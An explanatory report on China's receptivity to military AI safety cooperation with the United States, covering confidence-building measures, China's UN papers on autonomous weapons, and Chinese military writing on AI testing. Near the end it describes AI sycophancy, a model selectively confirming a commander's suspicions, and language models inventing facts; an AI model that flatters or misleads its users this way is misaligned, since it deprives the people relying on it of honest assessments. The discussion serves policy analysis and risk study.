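# Chinese receptivity to military AI safety cooperation with the United States

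## What military AI safety cooperation means and who speaks for China

Military AI safety cooperation is joint or reciprocal work by states to keep the AI in their armed forces reliable and under human control. It ranges from small steps, such as agreeing on a definition, to more demanding ones, such as exchanging test results. China and the United States lead the development of AI, and both are building it into sensors, command systems and weapons. An accident with one country's system could draw in the other, so both governments have a reason to work together on safety even while they compete. It is less clear how far China is willing to cooperate, and in what form.

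China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call their modernization with AI and related technologies intelligentization (*zhinenghua*). *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) cites an analysis of 343 PLA equipment contracts in which researchers found seven areas of AI investment, from predictive maintenance to automated target recognition. Stokes adds that there is little public information about what the PLA has fielded. Outsiders cannot inspect the systems, so they must judge China's interest in safety by what its institutions publish and do.

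### How one side's failure endangers the other

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, describes three kinds of technical fault that can start a crisis. The AI model may contain an error that engineers can identify, or one that they can't because nobody can trace how the model reaches its outputs. The model may also work correctly but receive a bad signal, as when weather or conditions in space distort what a sensor picks up.

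Models also fail when conditions change. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that armed forces are especially exposed because machine learning needs large sets of examples, which may not exist for rare events such as a nuclear attack. A system can outperform people in the laboratory and then fail badly in surroundings its designers did not foresee.

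Human operators are another weak point because they tend to accept what a machine recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, argued that neither military can assume it is immune, and that this makes automation bias a promising subject for cooperation between them.

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat meets a Chinese coast guard cutter in the South China Sea. Glare distorts the camera image, and the boat's software, trained mostly on merchant traffic, mistakes the cutter's turn for the start of a collision. A supervisor ashore sees the warning and accepts it because the software was right on every earlier patrol. The boat swerves across the cutter's bow. By the time the supervisor doubts the warning, the radio link has dropped and he cannot recall the boat. The Chinese captain must decide whether Washington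 ordered the manoeuvre. If he rams the boat or calls in aircraft, a sensor fault becomes a crisis between two governments, even though his own side's software works perfectly.

The example is invented, but CNAS pointed out that drones had already figured in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas. It also noted that a machine without a radio link cannot receive an order to stop, and that an adversary may be unable to tell an intended act from an unintended one. CNAS further argued that a human crew can follow guidance such as "defend our claims but don't start a war", while a machine only executes its programming. This last argument is weaker now, because today's models interpret broad instructions far better than those of 2021 did. Lost radio links and unclear intent remain problems however capable the software is.

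Fear of a rival can also weaken testing before any encounter at sea. CNAS describes a race to the bottom in which each military shortens its tests because it expects the other to deploy first, leaving both with systems more prone to accidents.

The Chinese and US militaries have had rules for air and sea encounters since 2014. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review the past year of practice under those rules, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting contains nothing on autonomous craft.

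### Forms of cooperation, from least to most intrusive

Rules and meetings of this sort are confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps, such as a notification or a hotline, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. The idea grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a leaders' hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a more formal arrangement that regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their warships. Arms control is more demanding because it requires a state to give up a weapon or some use of it.

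Arms control is especially hard to apply to AI. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, explained why in a reply to Sisson. The same software may run on civilian and military networks, and from outside a drone with AI looks much like a drone without it. Checking a promise would take so much access that either side might suspect espionage. Most proposals for the United States and China therefore concern what the two tell each other. They differ mainly in how much each military has to let the other see:

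1. Shared vocabulary: experts or officials from both countries publish definitions of the terms they use, so that each side knows what the other means by a phrase such as "loss of control".
2. Declared principles: governments state, separately or together, the rules they intend to follow, for instance that people will make nuclear launch decisions.
3. Incident notification: each side promptly tells the other when one of its AI-enabled systems has done something unintended.
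4. Exchange of TEVV principles and process documents: the two militaries swap descriptions of how they carry out testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that show whether a system works as intended and is fit for its use.
5. Joint exercises: officers from both countries rehearse an AI-related crisis together, around a table or in the field.
6. Test data: each side hands over results or data sets from trials of actual systems.

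The order is rough. A notification in the middle of a crisis could reveal more than a tabletop exercise.

Even the lightest form of cooperation takes effort. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security, and its members chose to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries instead of a shared one. The American glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has been expanded twice, most recently in January 2026. Its definition of meaningful human control has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target and the setting to judge whether the act is lawful; and designers have tested the weapon and trainers have prepared its users. Under that definition,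 a pledge of human control is partly a pledge about testing. Governments have not agreed on one definition, and they differ over which decisions people must make and how closely people must supervise the rest.

The maritime talks offer a model for incident notification. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adapts their format for a body that would also agree on definitions, share information routinely and review incidents afterwards.

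Several American specialists support exchanging testing procedures. Stokes recommended sharing "select information" about testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) processes. Kahl proposed sharing principles and process documents for AI in surveillance, command and weapons, but explicitly excluded code. Neither proposed sharing test data, which could show a rival where a system fails.

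CNAS raises a serious objection to this kind of exchange, which is that if it works, it makes the adversary's weapons more reliable and therefore more effective. A government has to decide whether it fears a rival's accidents more than a rival's competence. To make that choice easier, CNAS suggests describing only the bureaucratic process and withholding technical detail. That seems reasonable for process documents, but it would not work for test data, which is all technical detail.

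Such measures also do not always hold. India and China had several for their disputed border, but fighting still broke out there in 2020. CNAS thinks the agreements probably reduced the death toll, though, because both sides generally avoided using firearms.

### Who can speak for China

The Strategist's *How China commands its ‘people’s army’* stresses that the PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party and does not belong to the state. Xi Jinping leads the party and commands the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A commitment from Xi carries the most weight because every other body answers to him, but it tends to be general, and people below him have to put it into practice.

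The party's control of the army could make Chinese leaders either more or less interested in testing AI. Stokes observed that commanders may distrust AI whose behaviour they cannot predict, but that leaders preoccupied with loyalty may prefer programmable machines to people.

The Central Military Commission is the body that could order the PLA to share something, and a statement from one of its members would rank just below Xi's own. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported in August that two removals had left only two active members on a commission that once had seven. One of the men removed, Liu Zhenli, had been chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department, and the party expelled both in September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The only general left on the commission with Xi is Zhang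 Shengmin, whom the party promoted to its Politburo in October. Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) noted that he also holds a post in the military's discipline inspection body. American officials who want a senior operational counterpart for talks on AI testing may struggle to find one.

China's defence ministry has less authority over the military than the Pentagon does. It deals with foreign militaries, the press and other ministries, and one of its stated aims is to "disseminate China's national defense policies to the outside world", according to its website, quoted in Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025). Defense One's *Did China just demote its defense ministry?* (2024), by Shanshan Mei, a political scientist, and Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, explains that the minister is outside the chain of command for combat operations.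 It adds that the current minister, Admiral Dong Jun, did not receive the seat on the Central Military Commission that his predecessors traditionally held. Dong still represents the PLA abroad, and China Military Online's *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart* (2026) reports that he met the British defence secretary on 19 November 2026. A ministry statement is therefore good evidence of the official line, but weak evidence that anyone has told a PLA test centre to do anything.

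The ministry matters more than its minister's rank would suggest. The PLA's foreign contacts run through an Office for International Military Cooperation. The ministry and the commission each have an office of that name, and Sbragia and Allen (2022) concluded in *Managing the PLA’s Military Diplomacy* that the two are apparently one organization. Officers who arrive as the ministry's delegation may therefore be commission staff. The office also has an arms control section, whose known work includes overseeing China's duties under the chemical weapons treaty.

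The foreign ministry speaks for China at the United Nations and in most international talks on AI, and its arms control department handles questions about weapons. These diplomats can commit China to a text, but they do not run weapons tests and cannot order the PLA to describe how it runs them. Mei and Blasko judged in 2024 that the ministry had gained influence since Wang Yi, a Politburo member, took charge of it.

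The main military academies below the official level are the Academy of Military Sciences, which works on doctrine, and the National Defense University, which educates senior officers. Their publications show what the PLA is debating and what officers may say in print. In a February 2020 article, for example, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo advocated confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. CNAS read the article as a sign of interest in "at least some quarters" of the Chinese military, and one officer's article can't support a much broader conclusion.

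University scholars have the most freedom but the least authority. Many take part in Track II dialogues, which are talks between unofficial experts, or Track 1.5 dialogues, which also include officials. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that such talks have continued through several tense years and covered topics from terminology to confidence-building measures. Chinese participants have also proposed ideas in these talks, including joint crisis simulations. Their proposals commit nobody and are useful mainly as a guide to what Beijing might tolerate, though they gain weight if an official later repeats them.

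### Five kinds of evidence

The less a government gives up to make a gesture, the less the gesture reveals about its intentions. Texts require the least of a government and are by far the most plentiful evidence. They include policy papers, speeches and readouts (each government's own published summary of a meeting, which may not match the other's). The occasion matters as much as the wording. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson declared in March 2026 that people must keep control of all relevant weapon systems. He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so his remark criticised Washington as well as stating a Chinese principle.

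Votes are harder to explain away, because the United Nations records them and other states can compare them from year to year. But voting for a broad resolution commits a state to little. An abstention may reflect dislike of the sponsor as easily as dislike of the content, so a delegation's explanation of its vote can be more informative than the vote.

Attendance shows that a government wants to hear the discussion and perhaps shape it, but it does not amount to consent. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts that, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), China endorsed the 2023 joint declaration in The Hague but abstained from the 2024 document in Seoul. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both China and the United States withheld their endorsement at the 2026 summit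 in A Coruña.

The choice of Chinese delegates for the Geneva talks of May 2024 matters because the make-up of a delegation indicates what a government is prepared to settle. Diplomats can negotiate principles on their own, but an exchange of TEVV documents would need people who know how the PLA tests its systems and have permission to discuss it. Sending engineers or commission staff would therefore be a stronger sign of willingness to cooperate than a warm speech.

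The hardest test of a channel is whether it survives a political dispute. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported that Dong Jun declined a meeting with his American counterpart in November 2024, the first breakdown in a year. Mei and Blasko had written a few months earlier that military contacts were often the first to suffer when relations grew tense, and that Beijing may regard them as leverage for political agreement. A government that wanted a channel for safety would have most reason to keep it open during a dispute, when a misreading is most likely. The two militaries are talking again. Their working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to a defence ministry statement in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). But they met while both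 governments said they were carrying out their presidents' agreements, so the meeting is weak evidence of whether the group would keep meeting in a crisis.

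## China's official papers on military AI, from 2018 to 2025

China set out its position on military AI in five main texts between 2018 and 2025. Its diplomats submitted four to UN bodies, and the government's information office published the fifth, a white paper. None came from the Central Military Commission, so none is an order to the PLA. But they are the fullest account of what Beijing says it wants, and an American official hoping to propose an exchange on testing would probably start by looking in them for wording to build on.

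### The definition of an unacceptable weapon

China wrote two of the papers for talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. States had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons there since 2014, and 84 countries attended the April 2018 session, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018). The talks run by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

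China brought a working paper to that session, and Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quoted the five characteristics by which it defined such weapons. Four years later China used nearly the same list to describe "unacceptable" systems in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
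2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, the setting or the target.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities further than people expected.

China suggested that states ban weapons with all five characteristics, along the lines of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. The ban would not cover a weapon with only four. China also described "acceptable" systems, which may be highly autonomous as long as people always control them, can suspend them at any time and use them within the law of war. Each country would choose its own rules for these systems.

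Loitering munitions show how little China's ban would cover. These are drones with warheads that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. Bode (2023) counts them among the systems that could qualify as autonomous weapons, and armed forces reportedly use them already. One such munition might search for radar transmitters and pick its own target, but allow an operator to recall it at any moment before impact. It would be lethal, which is the first characteristic. It would lack the second because the operator can intervene, and the third because the operator can recall it. It would also lack the fourth and fifth, because it attacks only radars and its software doesn't change in flight. With only one of the five characteristics, it would not be covered by China's ban.

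If jamming cuts the radio link, nobody can stop the munition any more. It then has at most three of the characteristics, so the ban still does not apply. But it no longer fits China's description of an acceptable system either, because people can't suspend it. Any weapon that keeps flying after losing its link fits neither definition. People who study accidents at sea worry about this kind of failure.

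Even without the others, the fourth characteristic would mean the ban adds almost nothing to existing law. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a machine that kills regardless of target is unlawful however autonomous it is.

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako called the resulting line remarkably narrow and found that China had kept to it through the Geneva sessions of 2025. The Chinese glossary of AI terms from Tsinghua CISS repeats it, so the official wording has also entered the unofficial dialogue with Brookings. Chinese delegates do not accept that the line is narrow. Researchers quoted in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons* interviewed some of them, and these delegates thought that technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight at all, especially in advanced countries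 such as the United States. That is a reason to worry about the second characteristic, but it does not explain why China would ban a weapon only if it also had the other four.

China's support for a ban has also shifted. Kania recounts that China backed a binding protocol in a paper of December 2016 but left that support out of its paper of April 2018. A few days later, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban, though only on using the weapons. Wareham recorded that the proposal did not cover developing or producing them, so a state could have built and stockpiled even a weapon with all five characteristics. The 2022 paper again raised the idea of a legal instrument. More recently, Mako writes, Chinese diplomats have said that they would support one when conditions are ripe, meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. That agreement could take a very long time because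 the forum works by consensus.

The most promising passage on safety cooperation comes near the end of the 2022 paper, where China says it supports exchanges on reducing the risks of acceptable weapons through "case studies, scenario workshop, practice exchanges, etc." This is the closest any of the five texts comes to describing an activity that officers or engineers from two countries could do together. A scenario workshop resembles a tabletop exercise, and practice exchanges could in principle cover how each side tests its weapons. China also encouraged more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution, which would need technical work. But it addressed the passage to "all parties" and did not offer to host anything.

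### The position paper of December 2021

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) came between the two working papers and is broader than either, covering military AI in general and not only weapons that select their own targets. It has eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted it to a CCW review conference on 13 December 2021 and called it China's first proposal on regulating the military applications of AI (Xinhua, 2021).

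The paper's concerns about strategic miscalculation are close to American ones. The ministry wanted countries to keep military AI from deepening miscalculation, eroding trust and escalating conflicts. But its remedy was restraint, above all by "major countries", which it said should not seek "absolute military advantage". It also urged countries to show more self-restraint in research and development, and said AI must never become a tool for starting wars or pursuing hegemony. It did not propose a hotline, a notification or any other way for two militaries to clear up a misunderstanding.

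The paper says that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and that countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. The ministry did not say which systems are relevant. The suspension requirement is more useful because an engineer can test whether the stop command works under jamming. The paper also says that people remain ultimately responsible for what the systems do and that operators need training.

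The word "testing" does not appear in the paper. In the closest passages, the ministry called on countries to make AI more secure, reliable and manageable, build up their capacity to assess and control it, and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. Avoiding premature use implies testing a system before fielding it, so this may be the paper's best opening for a conversation about TEVV. The ministry also wanted countries to research AI's potential risks, regulate different categories of system differently, and restrict the military use of AI data, though it did not specify what that last restriction would cover.

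The ministry used the heading on international cooperation to ask developed countries to help developing ones govern AI, and to oppose "man-made barriers" in science and technology, a complaint about export controls that is part of a wider Chinese objection to American policy. It made no safety proposal there. Under rule-making, it called for policy dialogue and exchanges among states, with companies, researchers and international organizations also involved, and hoped that these would lead to a universal regime.

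Nearly all of these sentences have "countries" as their grammatical subject. The ministry said what countries need to do but hardly ever what China would do. This is normal for statements of principle in UN documents, but it means that the paper commits China only as one of those countries.

### The two texts of 2025

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, which led to a report by the Secretary-General (UNODA, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*). China submitted its views in April 2025 in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*. In November the State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the first white paper on the subject since 2005 (Rust, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms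 Control*, 2025). The white paper's passage on military AI is only a few paragraphs long. The table paraphrases what the two texts contain on testing, safety and exchange.

| Subject | Submission to the Secretary-General, April 2025 | White paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | States should promote a system of testing and assessment based on levels of AI risk. | China stresses the need for a quality control system and a mechanism for responding to risks. |
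| Safety and reliability | States should assess risks in advance, train personnel and improve their laws and ethical guidelines, so that AI becomes safer and easier to control. | China gives development and security equal weight, and strengthens education in military ethics and security. |
| Human control | People bear final responsibility and must control "relevant" weapon systems. | The same, in order to prevent unauthorized actions. |
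| Miscalculation | States should avoid misunderstandings and an arms race. | Military AI should help to build trust and preserve strategic stability. China will not join an AI arms race. |
| Proliferation | States should reduce the risks without hindering peaceful uses. | China takes "necessary measures". |
| Exchange with other states | China is willing to discuss its "people-centered approach" with all parties. States should hold dialogues, coordinate policy and help one another build capacity. | China takes part in UN and CCW discussions and supports a universal mechanism. |

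Of the four texts from 2021 onwards, only the April submission explicitly mentions testing military AI. The sentence that does so ends with a call for management that allows a "rapid and effective response", words China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already used in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which is about AI in general. The sentence was probably borrowed from civilian policy, and if so, it is weak evidence that anyone in the PLA wants to talk about test methods.

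Unlike the earlier texts, the white paper makes China itself the subject of the sentences on risk. But in the key sentence, China only stresses that a quality control system is necessary. It is unclear from that sentence whether the PLA has such a system, is building one, or has only been told that it should have one.

Both 2025 texts also omit the requirement, included in the 2021 and 2022 papers, that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. This is the part of China's position on human control that outsiders could most easily test. China has not withdrawn the requirement, since both texts cite the 2021 paper with approval, and it may have been left out only for brevity.

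### Procedures, verification and partners

None of the texts from 2021 to 2025 names a test procedure, a technical standard or an institution to carry out the assessments. They also propose no way for one state to check what another has done, and make no offer to the United States or any other single country. China volunteers in its own name for only one exchange, in the April submission, and that exchange is about a concept.

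Some of this is ordinary reticence. China is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but Mako observes that China reveals very little about how it conducts those reviews. He adds that other major powers disclose similarly little.

The gap is harder to dismiss because the rest of the white paper is specific about China's cooperation in other fields. On nuclear weapons, the State Council Information Office cited an agreement with Russia on notifying each other of missile launches, advance notice of an intercontinental missile test in September 2024, and two editions of a glossary that China compiled with the other four recognized nuclear powers. In space, China issues collision alerts and has opened a satellite test centre to the public. Its chemical industry and other declared sites had received 701 international inspections by the end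 of 2024. On cybersecurity, the office named Russia, France, Germany, the EU and ASEAN as dialogue partners. The passage on military AI contains nothing comparable, although glossaries and notifications are among the less demanding forms of cooperation and China has accepted both for nuclear weapons.

The white paper's nuclear section may also explain why China has published principles on military AI but not documents about testing. It argues that states should decide on transparency voluntarily, and that in present conditions openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical significance. If Beijing takes the same view of AI, it will keep publishing principles for some time before it shares a document about testing. China also prefers large forums. Its *Working paper* (2025) for a November meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) called the convention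 the most appropriate place to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. The paper supported exchanging information on policy and law enforcement, without mentioning engineering.

### Whom the papers constrain

Critics have long argued that papers of this kind restrict other countries but not China. Kania pointed out that on the day in April 2018 when Chinese delegates called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A 2011 PLA dictionary defined an AI weapon far more broadly than the diplomats did, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. The PLA also has a concept of "legal warfare", which uses law to delegitimize an opponent. Kania suggested that Beijing might be trying to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue.

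Later writers reached similar conclusions. In 2021 The Next Web published an article titled *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons*, and the Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* interpreted the position paper as an attempt to look responsible. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) noted that China repeatedly backs a legal ban on autonomous weapons while promoting a narrow understanding of what they are. In August 2022 China urged self-restraint in research on autonomous weapons. Two months later, at the party congress, Xi called on the PLA to speed up the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces (quoted in Yuan, 2026).

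The charge is only half right about the definition. A ban that doesn't cover Chinese loitering munitions wouldn't cover American ones either, so it would constrain neither country. The passages on absolute advantage, hegemony and technology barriers are the lopsided ones. They describe policies that Beijing attributes to Washington, and China could endorse all of these passages without changing any of its own weapons programmes. The white paper accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority, so such language is almost certainly aimed at the United States.

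Kania doubted that the PLA would use fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders value central control and hesitate to trust even human subordinates with much initiative. If she is right, China gives up little by promising human control, but the promise is easier to believe for the same reason.

A good reply to the critics is that even an easily made promise has some value once a government has published it several times. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quoted the 2021 paper's words on miscalculation as evidence that the two countries share a concern. She also noted that the Chinese readout of Xi's meeting with Donald Trump in September 2026 affirmed that AI must stay under human control. By then Chinese diplomats had used much the same wording for five years, so they would find it awkward to object if an American counterpart repeated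 it to them.

An American negotiator could also ask what the formula means in practice. Can operators of China's loitering munitions still stop them when the link is jammed? Does the quality control system described in the white paper exist yet, and who runs it? Would China join a scenario workshop of the kind it supported in 2022? Chinese diplomats could probably answer the workshop question themselves, if Beijing approved, but they would need the PLA to answer the other two.

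## What Chinese military authors write about testing and trust in AI

The PLA publishes little about how it tests AI. But officers, weapons engineers and defence academics write about military AI in Chinese journals, mostly for one another, and some are frank about its faults. There is good evidence that these authors worry about unsafe AI and want China to test it better, but almost none that they favour working with the United States on testing.

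### A survey of 130 journal articles

The most detailed study of this writing is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bresnick searched CNKI, a large database of Chinese journals, for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". After checking every title and abstract, he read the 130 relevant articles in full and focused on the 59 that discuss barriers to developing or fielding military AI.

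Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight listed no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defence ties, and one came from researchers attached to government ministries. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, is the most common affiliation. The Academy of Military Sciences is not among the top seven, so the sample is a better guide to the views of engineers than to those of the people who write doctrine. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

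For each of the 59, Bresnick recorded the author's concerns about current technology, the difficulties of using it, and any recommendations for China. Openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so he also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. For example, if an engineer wrote that China should build standard test data for missiles, he inferred that China lacked such data. This is a sensible way to read cautious authors, but it means some of the "concerns" are his inferences from polite advice.

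Fear of escalation is also probably more common in his sample than among Chinese writers on military AI in general, because he searched for terms such as "strategic stability," which writers worried about escalation are more likely to use. More than half of the articles (71 of 130) do not discuss barriers. The study shows that official journals publish articles expressing worry, but it can't show how common that worry is.

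Bresnick acknowledges other limits. Many of the authors have no access to secret programmes, and those who do could not write about them. He does not claim that any of the authors has influence within the PLA. Authors may censor themselves, and the state may remove whole publications from the database. Censorship probably makes criticism look less common than it is, although authors take no risk in calling for human control of AI, which is official policy.

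The sample is also old, ending a month after the release of ChatGPT. Several authors described AI as "weak", suited only to narrow tasks and poor at abstract concepts, which no longer fits today's models. Their complaints about missing data, jammed links and inadequate tests remain more relevant because they don't depend on how capable the model is.

### Why the authors distrust AI

The authors complain most about explainability, meaning whether people can tell how a system reached its output. An officer who can't see why a machine recommends a strike has no good way to tell sound advice from bad. He may ignore the machine, which would waste the PLA's money, or follow it blindly, and the articles express both fears. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, two PLA-affiliated authors, warned in 2022 that relying too heavily on such systems could lead to automation bias and unintended escalation.

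Other complaints are specific to China. Li Bo-xia and three co-authors pointed out in 2022 that the PLA has little combat data for training intelligent weapons, since China has not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others feared that an enemy could corrupt the training data or enter a network undetected.

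Bresnick found that the authors expected such faults to have serious consequences. They wrote that autonomous systems might attack civilians or friendly troops and that biased algorithms might raise false alarms. In two articles on nuclear forces, authors warned against using poorly explainable AI in nuclear command or early warning. Most of the authors Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could undermine strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control. In its summary of his later opinion article, CSET reported that many Chinese defence experts feared "uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, even to nuclear war.

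Not all of these fears are clearly about Chinese systems. Zeng Zilin, whom Bresnick cites repeatedly on trust, and Ma Zhixuan, who urged caution in applying AI, were both writing about how the US military uses it. Sun Haiyong warned that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely in an article about the American militarization of AI. One reviewer of the study suggested that a passage on cyberattacks escalating into war might simply repeat American literature.

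Writing about American failures may be a safe way to criticize the PLA, and Chinese readers may well understand it that way. But some of these passages could equally be meant as criticism of the United States. The articles on paper records and missing combat data are better evidence of worry about China's own AI, because they would not embarrass the United States.

### What they want from testing at home

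Only part of this literature deals with testing. Bresnick cites 12 articles in his passage on testing and evaluation, but several are quite specific. Xu Chenhua wrote in 2020 that intelligent weapons were still at an early stage of standardization, and called for standards covering algorithms, data, communications networks and the tests themselves. Without a common standard, two test centres can pass the same drone on different criteria, and the unit that receives it won't know which criteria it met.

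Xue Ying and Fang Chao, who worked at a laboratory at Tsinghua University, wrote in 2021 that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with other military powers'. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement. Xue and Fang also wrote that testers struggle to evaluate how intelligent a system is, and that people won't trust a system whose abilities nobody can verify.

Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, also in 2021, pointed out that under any standard, testers can't fully evaluate an autonomous weapon because they can't try it in every situation it might meet. If a drone's behaviour depended on only ten conditions, such as visibility and jamming, and each had five possible settings, there would be almost ten million combinations to test. A real battlefield has far more than ten conditions. Niu and Wang added that the tests themselves can be dangerous.

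They and others proposed remedies that would be familiar to an American test engineer. Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou wanted standard data sets for testing AI-guided missiles. Others wanted better simulations and dedicated sites for testing uncrewed equipment. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang argued that every supplier, from device makers to network operators, should rigorously test its own part before the parts are combined. For a drone swarm, that means testing each drone alone and then the whole swarm.

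At least some Chinese specialists want better testing, mostly because they want weapons that work. This often leads to the same tests that a safety specialist would ask for, since a missile that turns on its own fleet is both unsafe and useless. The two aims differ when failures are rare. A commander might accept a system that performs superbly 999 times and starts an unwanted battle the thousandth time, but the opposing country would not.

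### AI as a chance to overtake the United States

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors in 2017. Bresnick found that the authors he studied tend to share this hope. They expect AI to find targets faster, guide strikes more precisely and coordinate swarms of drones. They often call AI a double-edged sword but appear to favour developing it anyway, because they see it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

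Most Chinese military authors also believe that the United States is ahead, while American officials worry about falling behind China. This makes it harder to argue for restraint in either country.

Recent Chinese writing is no less eager. PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), a November article on how AI empowers military operations, opens by calling that subject key to gaining an advantage in combat. Sun (2026), in *强军利器的人工智能技术*, describes AI as an important pillar of a stronger army, though he writes for an automation journal and advises a civilian engineering association. For authors who think this way, testing is part of catching up with the United States, and they have no obvious reason to show the results to Washington.

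### PLA Daily on human command and model errors

PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so it is closer to the PLA's leadership than any of the journals. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for set phrases about AI and command. The number of articles stating that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

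Most of that increase reflects PLA Daily's growing coverage of AI. The newspaper's AI-related articles rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share containing assurances of the commander's authority rose only from about 5% to 6%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which is close to the growth in those assurances.

Lim cautions that the counts show what the PLA is willing to endorse repeatedly, but not what individual officers believe, because nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional approval. His method counts phrases and does not interpret each article closely.

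The usual argument for human command also has little to do with reliability. A 2025 article cited by Lim argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This argument would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake. Articles about particular faults are therefore better evidence of whether the PLA worries about faulty models.

In June 2026, PLA Daily published an article that called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" and urged action against it (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. The article attributed it to how developers train models, including their use of human feedback, and warned that it could cause miscalculation, losses and collateral damage as armed forces bring generative AI into command, intelligence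 and wargaming.

This criticism exposes a problem that keeping a person in charge does not solve. A commander who already suspects that an American exercise is cover for an attack might ask a model to assess the exercise, and reveal his suspicion in how he words the question. The model might then select the evidence that fits and play down the rest. The commander would still make the decision himself, as PLA Daily says he should, but the model would only have repeated his own opinion to him with more confidence. Testers would have to check whether the model gives the same assessment to a commander who expects the opposite.

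*China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026), an article on the aviation site MiGFlug, reported that staff at the institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter had warned in a Chinese journal that June of a related problem, that language models invent facts. A model might, for example, give designers a plausible but false figure for a foreign radar, and they might shape an aircraft around it.

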